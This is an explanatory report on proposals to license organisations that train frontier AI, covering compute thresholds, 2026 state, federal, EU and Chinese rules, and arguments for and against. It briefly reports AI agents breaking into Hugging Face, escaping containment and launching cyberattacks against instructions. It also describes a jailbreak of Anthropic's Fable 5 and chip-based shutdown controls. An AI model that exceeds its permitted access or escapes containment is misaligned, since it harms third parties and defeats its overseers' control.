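# Public vetting and periodic licensing of the organisations that may train frontier AI

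## What it means to license an organisation to train frontier AI

Under proposals to license frontier AI developers, a public authority would decide which organisations may train the most capable AI models. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the limit of current capability. Each would need an organisation licence, granted to it by name, and training such models without one would be unlawful. The authority, or licensor, would grant licences only to applicants that pass a fitness test, which requires the organisation, its owners and its managers all to meet a standard of honesty, competence and control. In the fullest version of the proposal, the licensor would examine applicants in public, and every licence would expire on a fixed date unless the holder qualified again.

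OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought AI licensing to wide attention in 2023 when he asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". A former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission responded in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Altman's "effort" could mean a company or a model, and an agency that licensed companies would be quite different from one that licensed models.

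### What training a frontier model takes

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides development into acquiring hardware, training and deployment. The hardware is a cluster of typically thousands of specialised AI chips, which the developer owns or rents from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The model starts as a structure filled with random numbers. During training, the chips run huge quantities of data through it and adjust the numbers until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether through a website or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

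Legislators measure the size of a training run by counting arithmetical operations. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for laboratory staff. If a developer had 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the cluster would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour, the run would cost close to $140 million. This illustrative cost is of the same order as the threshold in a House bill now before Congress on emergency shutdown powers, which would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

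Besides renting chips, a developer pays for data, for experiments before the main run and for runs that fail. It also needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together for months and notice when training is going wrong, and few people have done that at full scale. Only a handful of companies train at the frontier because an organisation needs the chips, the staff and the money all at once. These requirements also make licensing at least conceivable, since there would be few applicants and a large cluster is hard to hide.

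Adapting a model that someone else has already paid to train takes far less computing power than training a new one at the frontier. The Brookings essay quotes a leaked Google email whose author thought that one person with "a beefy laptop" could now do useful experiments in an evening, which is true of adaptation but not of frontier training.

The number of operations used to train a model is only a proxy for how dangerous it might be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. It concedes that this definition is too imprecise for a regulator and suggests a computing threshold as a starting point. It also warns that better data and algorithms can produce the same performance with less computing. A licensor that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ operations would gradually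 miss developers that had learned to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

### Registration, certification, approval and licence

Governments have several ways of keeping track of an activity, and people often call all of them licensing.

Registration requires an organisation to tell the authority who it is and what it does. The authority records this information without judging it, much as an official enters a new business name on a public register. Certification adds a judgement, because somebody checks a product or practice against a standard before issuing a mark. Where certification is voluntary, those without the mark may carry on, just as a grower can sell carrots without an organic label.

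Model approval is permission that the authority gives for a single model before the developer trains it, uses it internally or releases it. It resembles ordinary product regulation. The Brookings essay gives the example of the Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that had to meet FCC criteria because it emitted a weak radio signal. (The FCC calls its seal a certification, an example of how loosely people use these terms.) The FCC had to assess the toy's signal but didn't need to ask whether the toymaker's directors were honest.

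Under a licensing system, an organisation without a licence may not lawfully train frontier AI. England's Parliament likewise barred landlords from opening alehouses without a licence in 1552, because of the "abuses and disorders" in them. The Brookings essay calls a licence "an act of exclusion" for this reason, but adds that the duties a licence imposes matter more to the public than the exclusion does.

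Most proposals for AI mix these instruments. Anderljung and colleagues discuss registration and reporting, voluntary certification, and licences for deployment and "potentially the development" of frontier models. Smith describes a system in which Microsoft holds a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI holds one to develop a model in them and then applies for another to deploy it. He also describes a single licence that a developer would obtain before starting and keep only by meeting conditions throughout training and deployment. This design is the closest to an organisation licence, but it lacks a fitness test for owners and managers, since Smith's conditions concern security, testing and monitoring.

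A licence lapses on a fixed date unless the holder renews it by qualifying again. To revoke a licence before then, the licensor must open proceedings and show that the holder has done wrong, whereas at renewal the holder must show that it is still fit. The length of the term matters a good deal when the technology moves quickly. At the 116 days per run assumed above, a developer could complete six runs back to back within a two-year term and about thirty within a ten-year one. At renewal the licensor would therefore be judging the organisation's record over several models, and a licensor that wanted a say over each model would need model approval as well.

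Public vetting is review in which the evidence, the hearings and the reasons for the decision are open to the public, and outsiders may object. Neighbours do this on a small scale when they oppose a bar's licence at a council meeting. Vetting of AI developers could hardly be completely open, because a full account of how a developer guards its model weights would help thieves. The licensor would have to decide what to withhold and explain why.

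### Four kinds of bad actor

"Bad actor" covers developers with different faults. A malicious developer trains a model to do harm, for instance to attack computer networks or help build a weapon. A reckless developer sees the danger and goes ahead anyway, perhaps because a rival is close behind. An incompetent or insecure developer means no harm but cannot control its models or keep others from stealing them. A power-seeking developer may be careful, skilled and well guarded, but it wants to use its models to gain irreversible control over markets, institutions or a state.

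Recklessness and poor control can be hard to tell apart from outside. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. An outsider cannot tell which this was without knowing what managers had been warned of and what they had decided. OpenAI had not released the model involved, so a rule requiring approval only before release would not have applied to it.

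A developer with poor security is probably the easiest kind to regulate through licensing. Inspectors can test its defences, question its staff and review its past incidents, and it has little reason to resist apart from cost. Recklessness is harder to observe, but it tends to show up in skipped tests and broken commitments. A reckless company also wants to keep training, so the threat of losing its licence matters to it.

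A malicious group would not apply for a licence, or would lie if it did. Licensing could still hinder such a group indirectly if chip sellers and cloud companies had to refuse unlicensed customers and licensed developers had to protect their weights from theft. Smith gives the example of a competing country stealing a finished model from a computing cluster with weak security. These measures would not constrain a government that runs its own training programme.

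A developer that seeks power is the hardest case for licensing. A fitness test could examine who owns the company, who can overrule its chief executive and what it has promised investors. But such a company has a strong incentive to present itself well, and once it holds a licence, the same law keeps out many potential rivals.

### What a review can do

A licensing review can have three effects. It can identify unfit organisations and keep them out (screening). It can make licence holders behave better because they fear losing the licence (discipline). It can also lead excluded people, money or models to reappear in another firm, under another owner or in another country (displacement).

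Refusing to renew the licence of a developer with poor security can have three effects, all of which can follow from a single decision. The refusal screens out the developer if the company stops training and its work ends there. It disciplines competitors if they read the decision and repair their own defences. It displaces the problem if the company's engineers move together to a new firm with the same investors and habits.

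Little can be learned from the number of refusals alone. A licensor may never refuse anyone because holders behave well for fear of losing their licences, or because it approves every application. If it refuses often, it may be catching unfit developers, or the people it excludes may keep returning through other organisations. To tell which, an investigator would have to follow the holders' conduct between reviews and trace where the excluded people and assets went.

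### The law in December 2026

No United States federal statute requires a developer to hold a licence to train a frontier model. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. A classified process for measuring cyber capabilities determines which models are covered, so the arrangement is far from public vetting. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. This clause limits how officials may interpret the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

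The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. However, the administration has separately made Anthropic suspend access to one model, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the federal framework a "de facto" licensing system for models.

The states have gone further, mostly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Kodama and Chen, these large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent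 risk of death or serious injury. Illinois will also require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, in *United States*.

New York comes closest to controlling who may train frontier AI. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened a registration portal. Under the section published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its required share. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially. Like a periodic licence, the statement covers a named organisation, expires, and is required to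 operate. But the developer only has to file and pay, whereas a licence would require it to pass a fitness test. The Act therefore creates a registration scheme backed by a strong sanction, though how strong is not yet clear. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

New York's registration duty also has a gap that matters for displacement. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A new company with rich backers and no sales could train a frontier model without registering, though it would still have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report.

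The European Union regulates at a lower threshold. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that use 10²⁵ operations or more to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A code of practice describes one way to comply, including outside evaluation of new models and deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen's January guide gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Act imposes these duties because of the models a company supplies, and does not require the company to prove first that it is fit to train them.

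China's best-known rules, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, also focus on regulating services. Providers of public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not apply to development that stays out of public use. They control what reaches the public more strictly than American disclosure laws do, but they place few limits on who may train models.

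None of these American, European or Chinese measures licenses a frontier developer as an organisation based on a test of its fitness. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework proposed in Washington that would make AI companies seek reapproval every ten years. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would license outside assessors but not developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

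Their prospects depend partly on the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). President Trump can still veto bills and has already threatened to do so, according to the Long Beach Post's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*. The state laws remain in force for now. The administration has tried to override them through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of the three is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

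## The case for licensing developers and reviewing them in public

Licensing frontier AI has prominent supporters, although none of the United States, the European Union and China has adopted an organisation licence. On 23 September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that "Frontier AI should be licensed like other critical technologies" and gave medicine, aviation and nuclear energy as examples (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France had convened the meeting, the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

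Bengio based his case on the companies' own admission that their products could cause a catastrophe. He told the Council that they "offer no convincing technical solutions". That summer, AI agents had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks, against instructions. The companies say they are locked in a race and would slow down if they could. Bengio replied that they can, because the race is "the product of choices", but that nobody should count on them to do so. If he is right, somebody outside the companies needs the power to stop them.

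Under his proposal, a developer would have to show independent experts that a system was both safe to train and safe to deploy. It would also have to monitor and report all security incidents, hold a licence and carry liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. They expect AI insurers to set standards, run audits and charge careless developers more. They also think markets can adapt faster than government regulation, so their argument for insurance doesn't depend on licensing.

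Insurance works only for harm that somebody can pay for. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, makes this the main reason for licensing. When a chemical plant explodes, victims can claim on its insurance or from a compensation fund. No fund could compensate for an existential catastrophe, so the public authority has to act before one happens. On this view, of Bengio's two instruments, insurance would make developers more careful about ordinary accidents, while the licence would guard against losses that no insurer could cover.

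Bengio doesn't specify in his speech whether the licence would cover a company or a model, and his three examples don't make this clear. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design and, separately, the airline that flies it. Drug regulators approve medicines and license the factories that make them. His demand for proof that "a system is safe to train" sounds like model approval. But he also wants companies that develop or host frontier systems to prove to the public that their products will not be dangerous, and a licensor could hardly judge that without examining how the company works.

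### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023, Altman asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for an agency that could grant and revoke licences, along with safety standards and independent audits. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, had asked senators that spring for guarantees of security before anyone deployed models above a certain size and capability.

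Anderljung and colleagues set out much of the reasoning in a paper that July. A model can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly. Once it is in use, its developer cannot reliably prevent people from misusing it, and its capabilities tend to spread to others. Regulators therefore have reason to act early, because the model may already have been copied by the time it causes harm. The paper proposed risk assessments before deployment, scrutiny by outside experts and monitoring afterwards, with licensing as one possible means of enforcement.

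The senators who led Altman's hearing, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a legislative framework in September 2023. They wanted an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep its licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could also audit applicants. Because these conditions cover a company's ongoing practices, the framework is closer to an organisation licence than most later proposals. However, it set no renewal date and did not require any test of the owners' honesty.

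Many later proposals focused on proof about the model. *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would require developers of the more dangerous systems to get a safety plan approved in advance. *Affirmative safety* (2024) borrowed the principle of proof from fields such as nuclear safety and would require a developer to show that its activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. The developer may use evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training history, as well as operational evidence about how it runs its work.

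Later in 2024 Bengio joined other scientists and governance experts in Venice to call for model registration, incident reporting and independently audited safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. According to IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024), the statement would require developers of models above set capability thresholds to present a safety case before deployment. In 2026 Bengio went further, calling for licences and for proof of safety before training as well as before deployment.

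Altman's emphasis has also changed. At the same Security Council meeting, he said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape them, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, which does not mention a licence. His position is compatible with licensing, but also with almost any other law a legislature might pass. Blumenthal and Hawley moved towards testing systems. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme.

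Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Their proposal would give outsiders a say over what a company releases, but the company could still train a model and use it internally before the assessment.

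### ControlAI's three licences

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out one of the more specific schemes. It proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators, each issuing three kinds of licence.

A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would have to present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how it would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. Cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application didn't significantly increase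 the model's capabilities.

The compute threshold is low. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a data centre would reach it with 250 chips, which would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 25,000 chips would take about 12 days. Most sites that needed a compute licence therefore could not train a frontier model alone in a useful time. The low threshold makes more sense as a precaution against a developer that spreads its training over many sites, or rents them under several names.

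ControlAI is clearer about what happens to a developer that breaks the rules than about one that fails to get a licence. A regulator could withdraw licences, delete a developer's systems and pursue it criminally for building systems with prohibited capabilities, such as escaping their designated environment. ControlAI would also prohibit superintelligent systems, whoever built them. An applicant that did not meet the safety requirements could not proceed. The scheme provides no appeal, no waiting period before reapplying, and no rule about what a refused developer may do with its chips or existing models.

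ControlAI's version for the United States describes the regulator in more detail. The President would nominate a panel of commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve staggered terms, with the seats split almost evenly between the parties. Fees from regulated companies could fund the agency, and a board of experts could order the shutdown of dangerous models. The proposal does not state how long a licence would last.

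Applicants for a training licence would also face no fitness test like the one for casino owners. They would submit a plan, and the regulator would judge whether it was good enough. A dishonest company could write an excellent plan, perhaps by hiring the same consultants as an honest one. To rely on the plan, the regulator would need some reason to believe the company would follow it even when that became expensive.

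### Aguirre's tiers

Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would base permission on what a system can do. In Chapter 8 of his online book *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes stricter rules for systems that combine more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He regards systems that are strong in all three as the most dangerous.

A developer would not need permission to train a system strong in only one of the properties. For a system strong in two, the developer would have to register with its national authority before training and get a safety case approved before deployment. For a system strong in all three, the authority would also have to approve a safety and security plan before training. Aguirre would set a hard limit above these tiers, initially 10²⁷ operations in total or 10²⁰ operations per second in use. He would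 make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, so that victims would not have to prove fault. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable.

These tiers classify systems, and under Aguirre's proposal the regulator would use safety cases and audits to decide whether to license their development and deployment. Two companies proposing the same system would therefore fall into the same tier even if one had a long record of concealing accidents. An auditor might notice that record, but the tiers don't make it a ground for refusing a licence.

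Aguirre does suggest something close to renewal. Specialised AI chips can contain security hardware that makes them run only with permission. A "governor", by default perhaps the company that sold the chips, could send a signed message allowing a fixed amount of training or use. Once the developer had used that amount, the chips would stop until they received another message. If each allowance were small, this would amount to what Aguirre calls "relatively continuous re-licensing of a model", and the governor could switch the model off by withholding the next message.

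A chip allowance could expire every day, far more often than any licensor could hold a hearing. But renewing it would normally involve checking how much computing a customer had used and for what model, and need not involve reassessing the managers. The mechanism might be more useful for enforcing a licensor's decision. If a developer failed its licence renewal, the governor could stop its chips without sending anyone to the data centre.

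### The missing renewal date and public hearing

Advocates have explained at some length why developers should need permission, but have written little about how long it should last or who may object. Neither ControlAI nor Aguirre sets a date by which a developer must qualify again or provides for a public hearing, and Bengio's speech includes neither feature. An exception on requalification is the framework proposed by Pramila Jayapal, a House Democrat, under which AI companies would need reapproval every ten years.

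Some of their arguments nevertheless point towards periodic renewal. A licensor that approves a safety plan is judging managers, owners and methods that may all have changed two years later. Without a fixed term, the licensor would have to notice the change itself and then act against a company that had probably become larger and better able to defend itself by then.

The argument for public review begins with Bengio's statement that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He objects that a small group in a handful of countries now decides how the technology develops. At a public hearing, an employee could contradict a manager's account of a safety test, and people exposed to the risk could question the company creating it. If the licensor had to publish its reasons, outsiders could compare how it treated different developers.

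Bengio's principle does not by itself require such hearings, though. Voters could also exercise control by electing a legislature that sets strict rules and leaves officials to apply them in private. A national hearing would also leave out some of the people affected. Bengio spoke of a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago who want the same things for their children, but only the father could expect a hearing before an American licensor. IPS Journal makes a similar complaint about the Security Council meeting itself. Apart from the member states' representatives, Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry, and nobody spoke for civil society. A licensor that wanted to follow Bengio's principle would have to decide whether foreigners could object, and how much weight to give their objections.

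### Why judge the organisation as well as the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for regulating at the level of the organisation. They want frontier AI rules to apply to large developers based on characteristics of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They expect such rules to cover five to ten firms in the United States. They compare developers with banks, where a failure of internal process can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually can't become more dangerous because its manufacturer has become careless.

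The first reason to review the organisation is that it may use a model long before releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the other models, systems and staff that the company used alongside it. The Hugging Face break-in offers some support for this concern, since it involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

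Another reason to license developers rather than models is that a model has no clear boundaries. Developers adjust its weights, combine it with other models and surround it with software that lets it use tools or work for longer. If every small change legally created a new model, developers would constantly be applying for approval. If only large changes counted, the regulator would have to define "large" in advance for techniques not yet invented. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the computing threshold California was then proposing.

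Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies across all its systems. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. These reports would suit periodic licensing because the licensor would have several by the renewal date and could check the company's disclosures against what later happened.

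Some of the most important safety decisions don't concern any particular model. Managers may fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages a safety system, guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to overrule them. Testing a model would not reveal any of these failures. The UN scientific panel on AI has reached a related conclusion from the technical side. Qinghua Lu, one of its members, asks for assurance "covering both the AI itself and the system around it", according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

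Strict rules that applied only once a developer had found a dangerous property in its model would also give developers a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid this by covering the company whatever its tests reveal. But an organisation licence could bring the problem back if the licensor treated every alarming test result as evidence that the developer was unfit. The licensor would need to punish developers more severely for concealing bad results than for reporting them, and developers would have to believe that it would.

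All this makes a good case for examining organisations, but not yet for licensing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which duties should follow once a company is covered. The options they list range from disclosure, through chief risk officers and independent audits, to supervision like that of nuclear plants at the far end, with operating licences and security clearances for staff. Ball has a separate plan based on private auditing. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that rules for the largest developers would miss smaller ones if dangerous capabilities became cheap.

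Judging the organisation also cannot replace judging the model, because an honest and competent developer may still train something it does not understand. Bengio's demand for proof that each system is safe would still apply even if every developer had passed a fitness test, so the stronger version of the proposal combines an organisation licence with model approval.

### From a dangerous activity to prior permission

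Danger alone doesn't show that an activity needs a licence. A homeowner can badly injure himself or a neighbour with a chainsaw, and most governments are content with safety standards for the saw and liability for the accident. To conclude that nobody should train frontier AI without passing a periodic public review, a supporter has to accept all of the following:

1. Training a frontier model, or using it internally, can cause severe harm before anyone releases it.
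2. Some of that harm would be impossible to reverse or compensate, so penalties afterwards would come too late.
3. The risk depends on who trains the model as well as on the model itself.
4. A licensor can tell an unfit developer from a fit one before the harm occurs.
5. Having to qualify again removes developers that have become unfit, or makes licence holders behave better.
6. Open evidence, hearings and objections lead to better decisions than a private review would.
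7. The people, money and models that the licensor excludes mostly stay out.
8. The licensor will not do more damage with its power than it prevents, and no milder rule would achieve as much.

The July incident supports the first premise on serious harm, though a break-in at another company is far less severe than a catastrophe. The second premise is hard to dispute for the worst outcomes Bengio describes, but people disagree about how likely those outcomes are. Ball and Ramakrishnan give good reasons for the third.

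The remaining premises are claims about how institutions behave, and arguments about AI can't establish them. No licensor has yet examined a frontier developer's fitness, or renewed or refused its licence, so the evidence has to come from fields where authorities have done comparable things for years, such as elections, courts, casinos and broadcasting.

Screening is especially demanding because the fourth and seventh premises must both hold. If a licensor identified 70% of unfit developers and half of those it excluded stayed out (both figures are assumed), screening would remove only 35% of unfit developers. If only a fifth stayed out, it would remove 14%.

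The prospect of review could lead developers to improve their security somewhat, but only if they believed that the licensor would notice poor security and be willing to deny a large company a licence because of it. If reviews never caught anyone, this effect would eventually fade.

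## The case that licensing moves bad actors or empowers the licensor

Critics of licensing often accept that frontier AI could do serious harm. They doubt the last two premises on that list, that excluded developers would mostly stay out and that the licensor would do less damage than it prevented. Some argue that a licence binds only those willing to obey it. Others worry more about the licensor, since an office that decides who may train AI has power over every company that wants to. This worry became less hypothetical in June 2026, when US officials began deciding who could use the newest models.

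### Developers who would never apply

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) replied that malicious developers could ignore the licensing rules. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that a government could catch such developers only by monitoring the data centres where training takes place. That might work while training was expensive, but as costs fell, inspectors would have to monitor smaller customers in more countries, so any threshold would "at most, buy a few years of time".

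There is some evidence that training costs fall quickly. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper. Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, took 384 chips and 60 days to train, which comes to about $800,000 at $1.44 per chip per hour, the lowest price quoted.

However, Falcon was far below the frontier as legislators now define it. If each chip sustained an assumed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the whole run took about 2 × 10²³ operations, one five-hundredth of California's threshold. A run at the threshold would cost about $140 million at the illustrative prices used earlier. If costs fell as fast as they did for image classifiers, training the same model would cost $1 million after about nine years. If they fell by an assumed two-thirds every year, it would take four and a half years.

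Since 2023, some costs have risen and others have fallen. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from late June 2026, Dean Ball, the co-author of *Entity-Based Regulation*, describes frontier models as enormously expensive and mentions data centres costing $100 billion. But he expects a capability that needs huge computing power today to need far less within six to 18 months. He applies this even to Mythos, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, though he gives no figure for the decline. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some models with freely downloadable weights are approaching the frontier in cybersecurity tests. The best closed models still lead at the hardest work, reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

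Kapoor and Narayanan's argument therefore still looks right for any fixed level of capability. It applies less well to frontier models, which remain too expensive for most malicious groups to train. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded at the time that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible.

Whether a few years' delay is worthwhile depends on the danger. According to Tom's Hardware, a preview of Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's makers didn't know about, in major operating systems and browsers. If for two years only a few companies could train such a model, engineers could use that time to repair many of those flaws. A delay would do less good against a danger that nobody knows how to fix.

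Byrd's *A+AI* (2024), a survey of threats from algorithms and AI, also lists licensing among the measures unlikely to accomplish much, because bad actors can ignore them. His own analysis partly counters this objection. He distinguishes bad actors with strong motives and plenty of money, such as the North Korean government, from those who lack one or the other. Rules would stop many of the weaker ones and let the authorities concentrate on the rest. He also notes that many frontier companies are headquartered in California or Washington State, where they are subject to American law.

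Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman who wrote the Brookings essay, has seen people evade licensing with cheap equipment. The FCC searches for pirate radio stations with direction-finding vehicles, and one station it shut down while he was chairman was an ordinary laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to follow, built from models anyone can download.

A pirate station's broadcasts reveal it, but somebody running a downloaded model at home may go unnoticed. However, Wheeler's pirates never had the reach of a licensed station. Similarly, an organisation licence wouldn't stop people from adapting downloaded models, but they would be far from able to train the next Mythos.

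### How incumbents could shape the test

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few hands. This is hard to reconcile with their first objection, because a rule that developers can easily ignore can't protect incumbents from competition. Both objections can hold only if some developers comply and others don't. An honest start-up that couldn't afford the review would then give up while a criminal group carried on, leaving less competition and the public no safer.

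Wheeler bases this expectation on the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally got theirs on the understanding that they would promote diverse voices, competition and fairness. Over the years the industry persuaded officials to weaken or drop many of these expectations. Exclusive use of the airwaves had brought the companies money, which gave them political influence that they used to protect their position. Wheeler was therefore wary when Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for a licensing agency for their own industry.

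Incumbents could shape an AI fitness test without bribing or even lobbying anyone. The licensor would need a standard, and Ball thinks the leading developers are best placed to write a good one. If the licensor adopted theirs, it would partly be checking how closely an applicant resembled OpenAI or Anthropic. A new company with a safer but unfamiliar method might do badly.

The cost of the review would also burden newcomers more. Suppose each applicant had to spend $20 million on it. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but a start-up that had raised $200 million would spend a tenth of its money before training anything.

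Kapoor and Narayanan add that concentration creates a security risk, because when thousands of applications use the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in all of them. They also argue that licensed companies would gain authority in policy debates and could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits to build and test advanced models, though few such groups could now pay for a frontier training run.

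### How the US government took control of releases in 2026

In Wheeler's account, companies gained influence over their regulator. In Washington in 2026, the administration gained influence over the companies.

The US government's relations with Anthropic were already bad. The company had raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Department of Defense had labelled it a "supply chain risk". The two sides were still fighting over that label in court. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos. That spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order, and Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory.

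On 2 June President Trump instead signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Under the White House text, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the classified threshold covers, and developers and officials then choose the "trusted partners" who receive those models early. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy pointed out that a developer must take part to learn whether its model is covered. He expected the scheme to gradually become compulsory, since a company that stayed out would also lose its say over who got early access.

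On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The technique essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that this had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could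 also find. Anthropic had a product to defend, but the government published no evidence that would let anyone check the company's account.

Two weeks later Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

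As OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a preview with about 20 companies on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it didn't want this to become "the long-term default".

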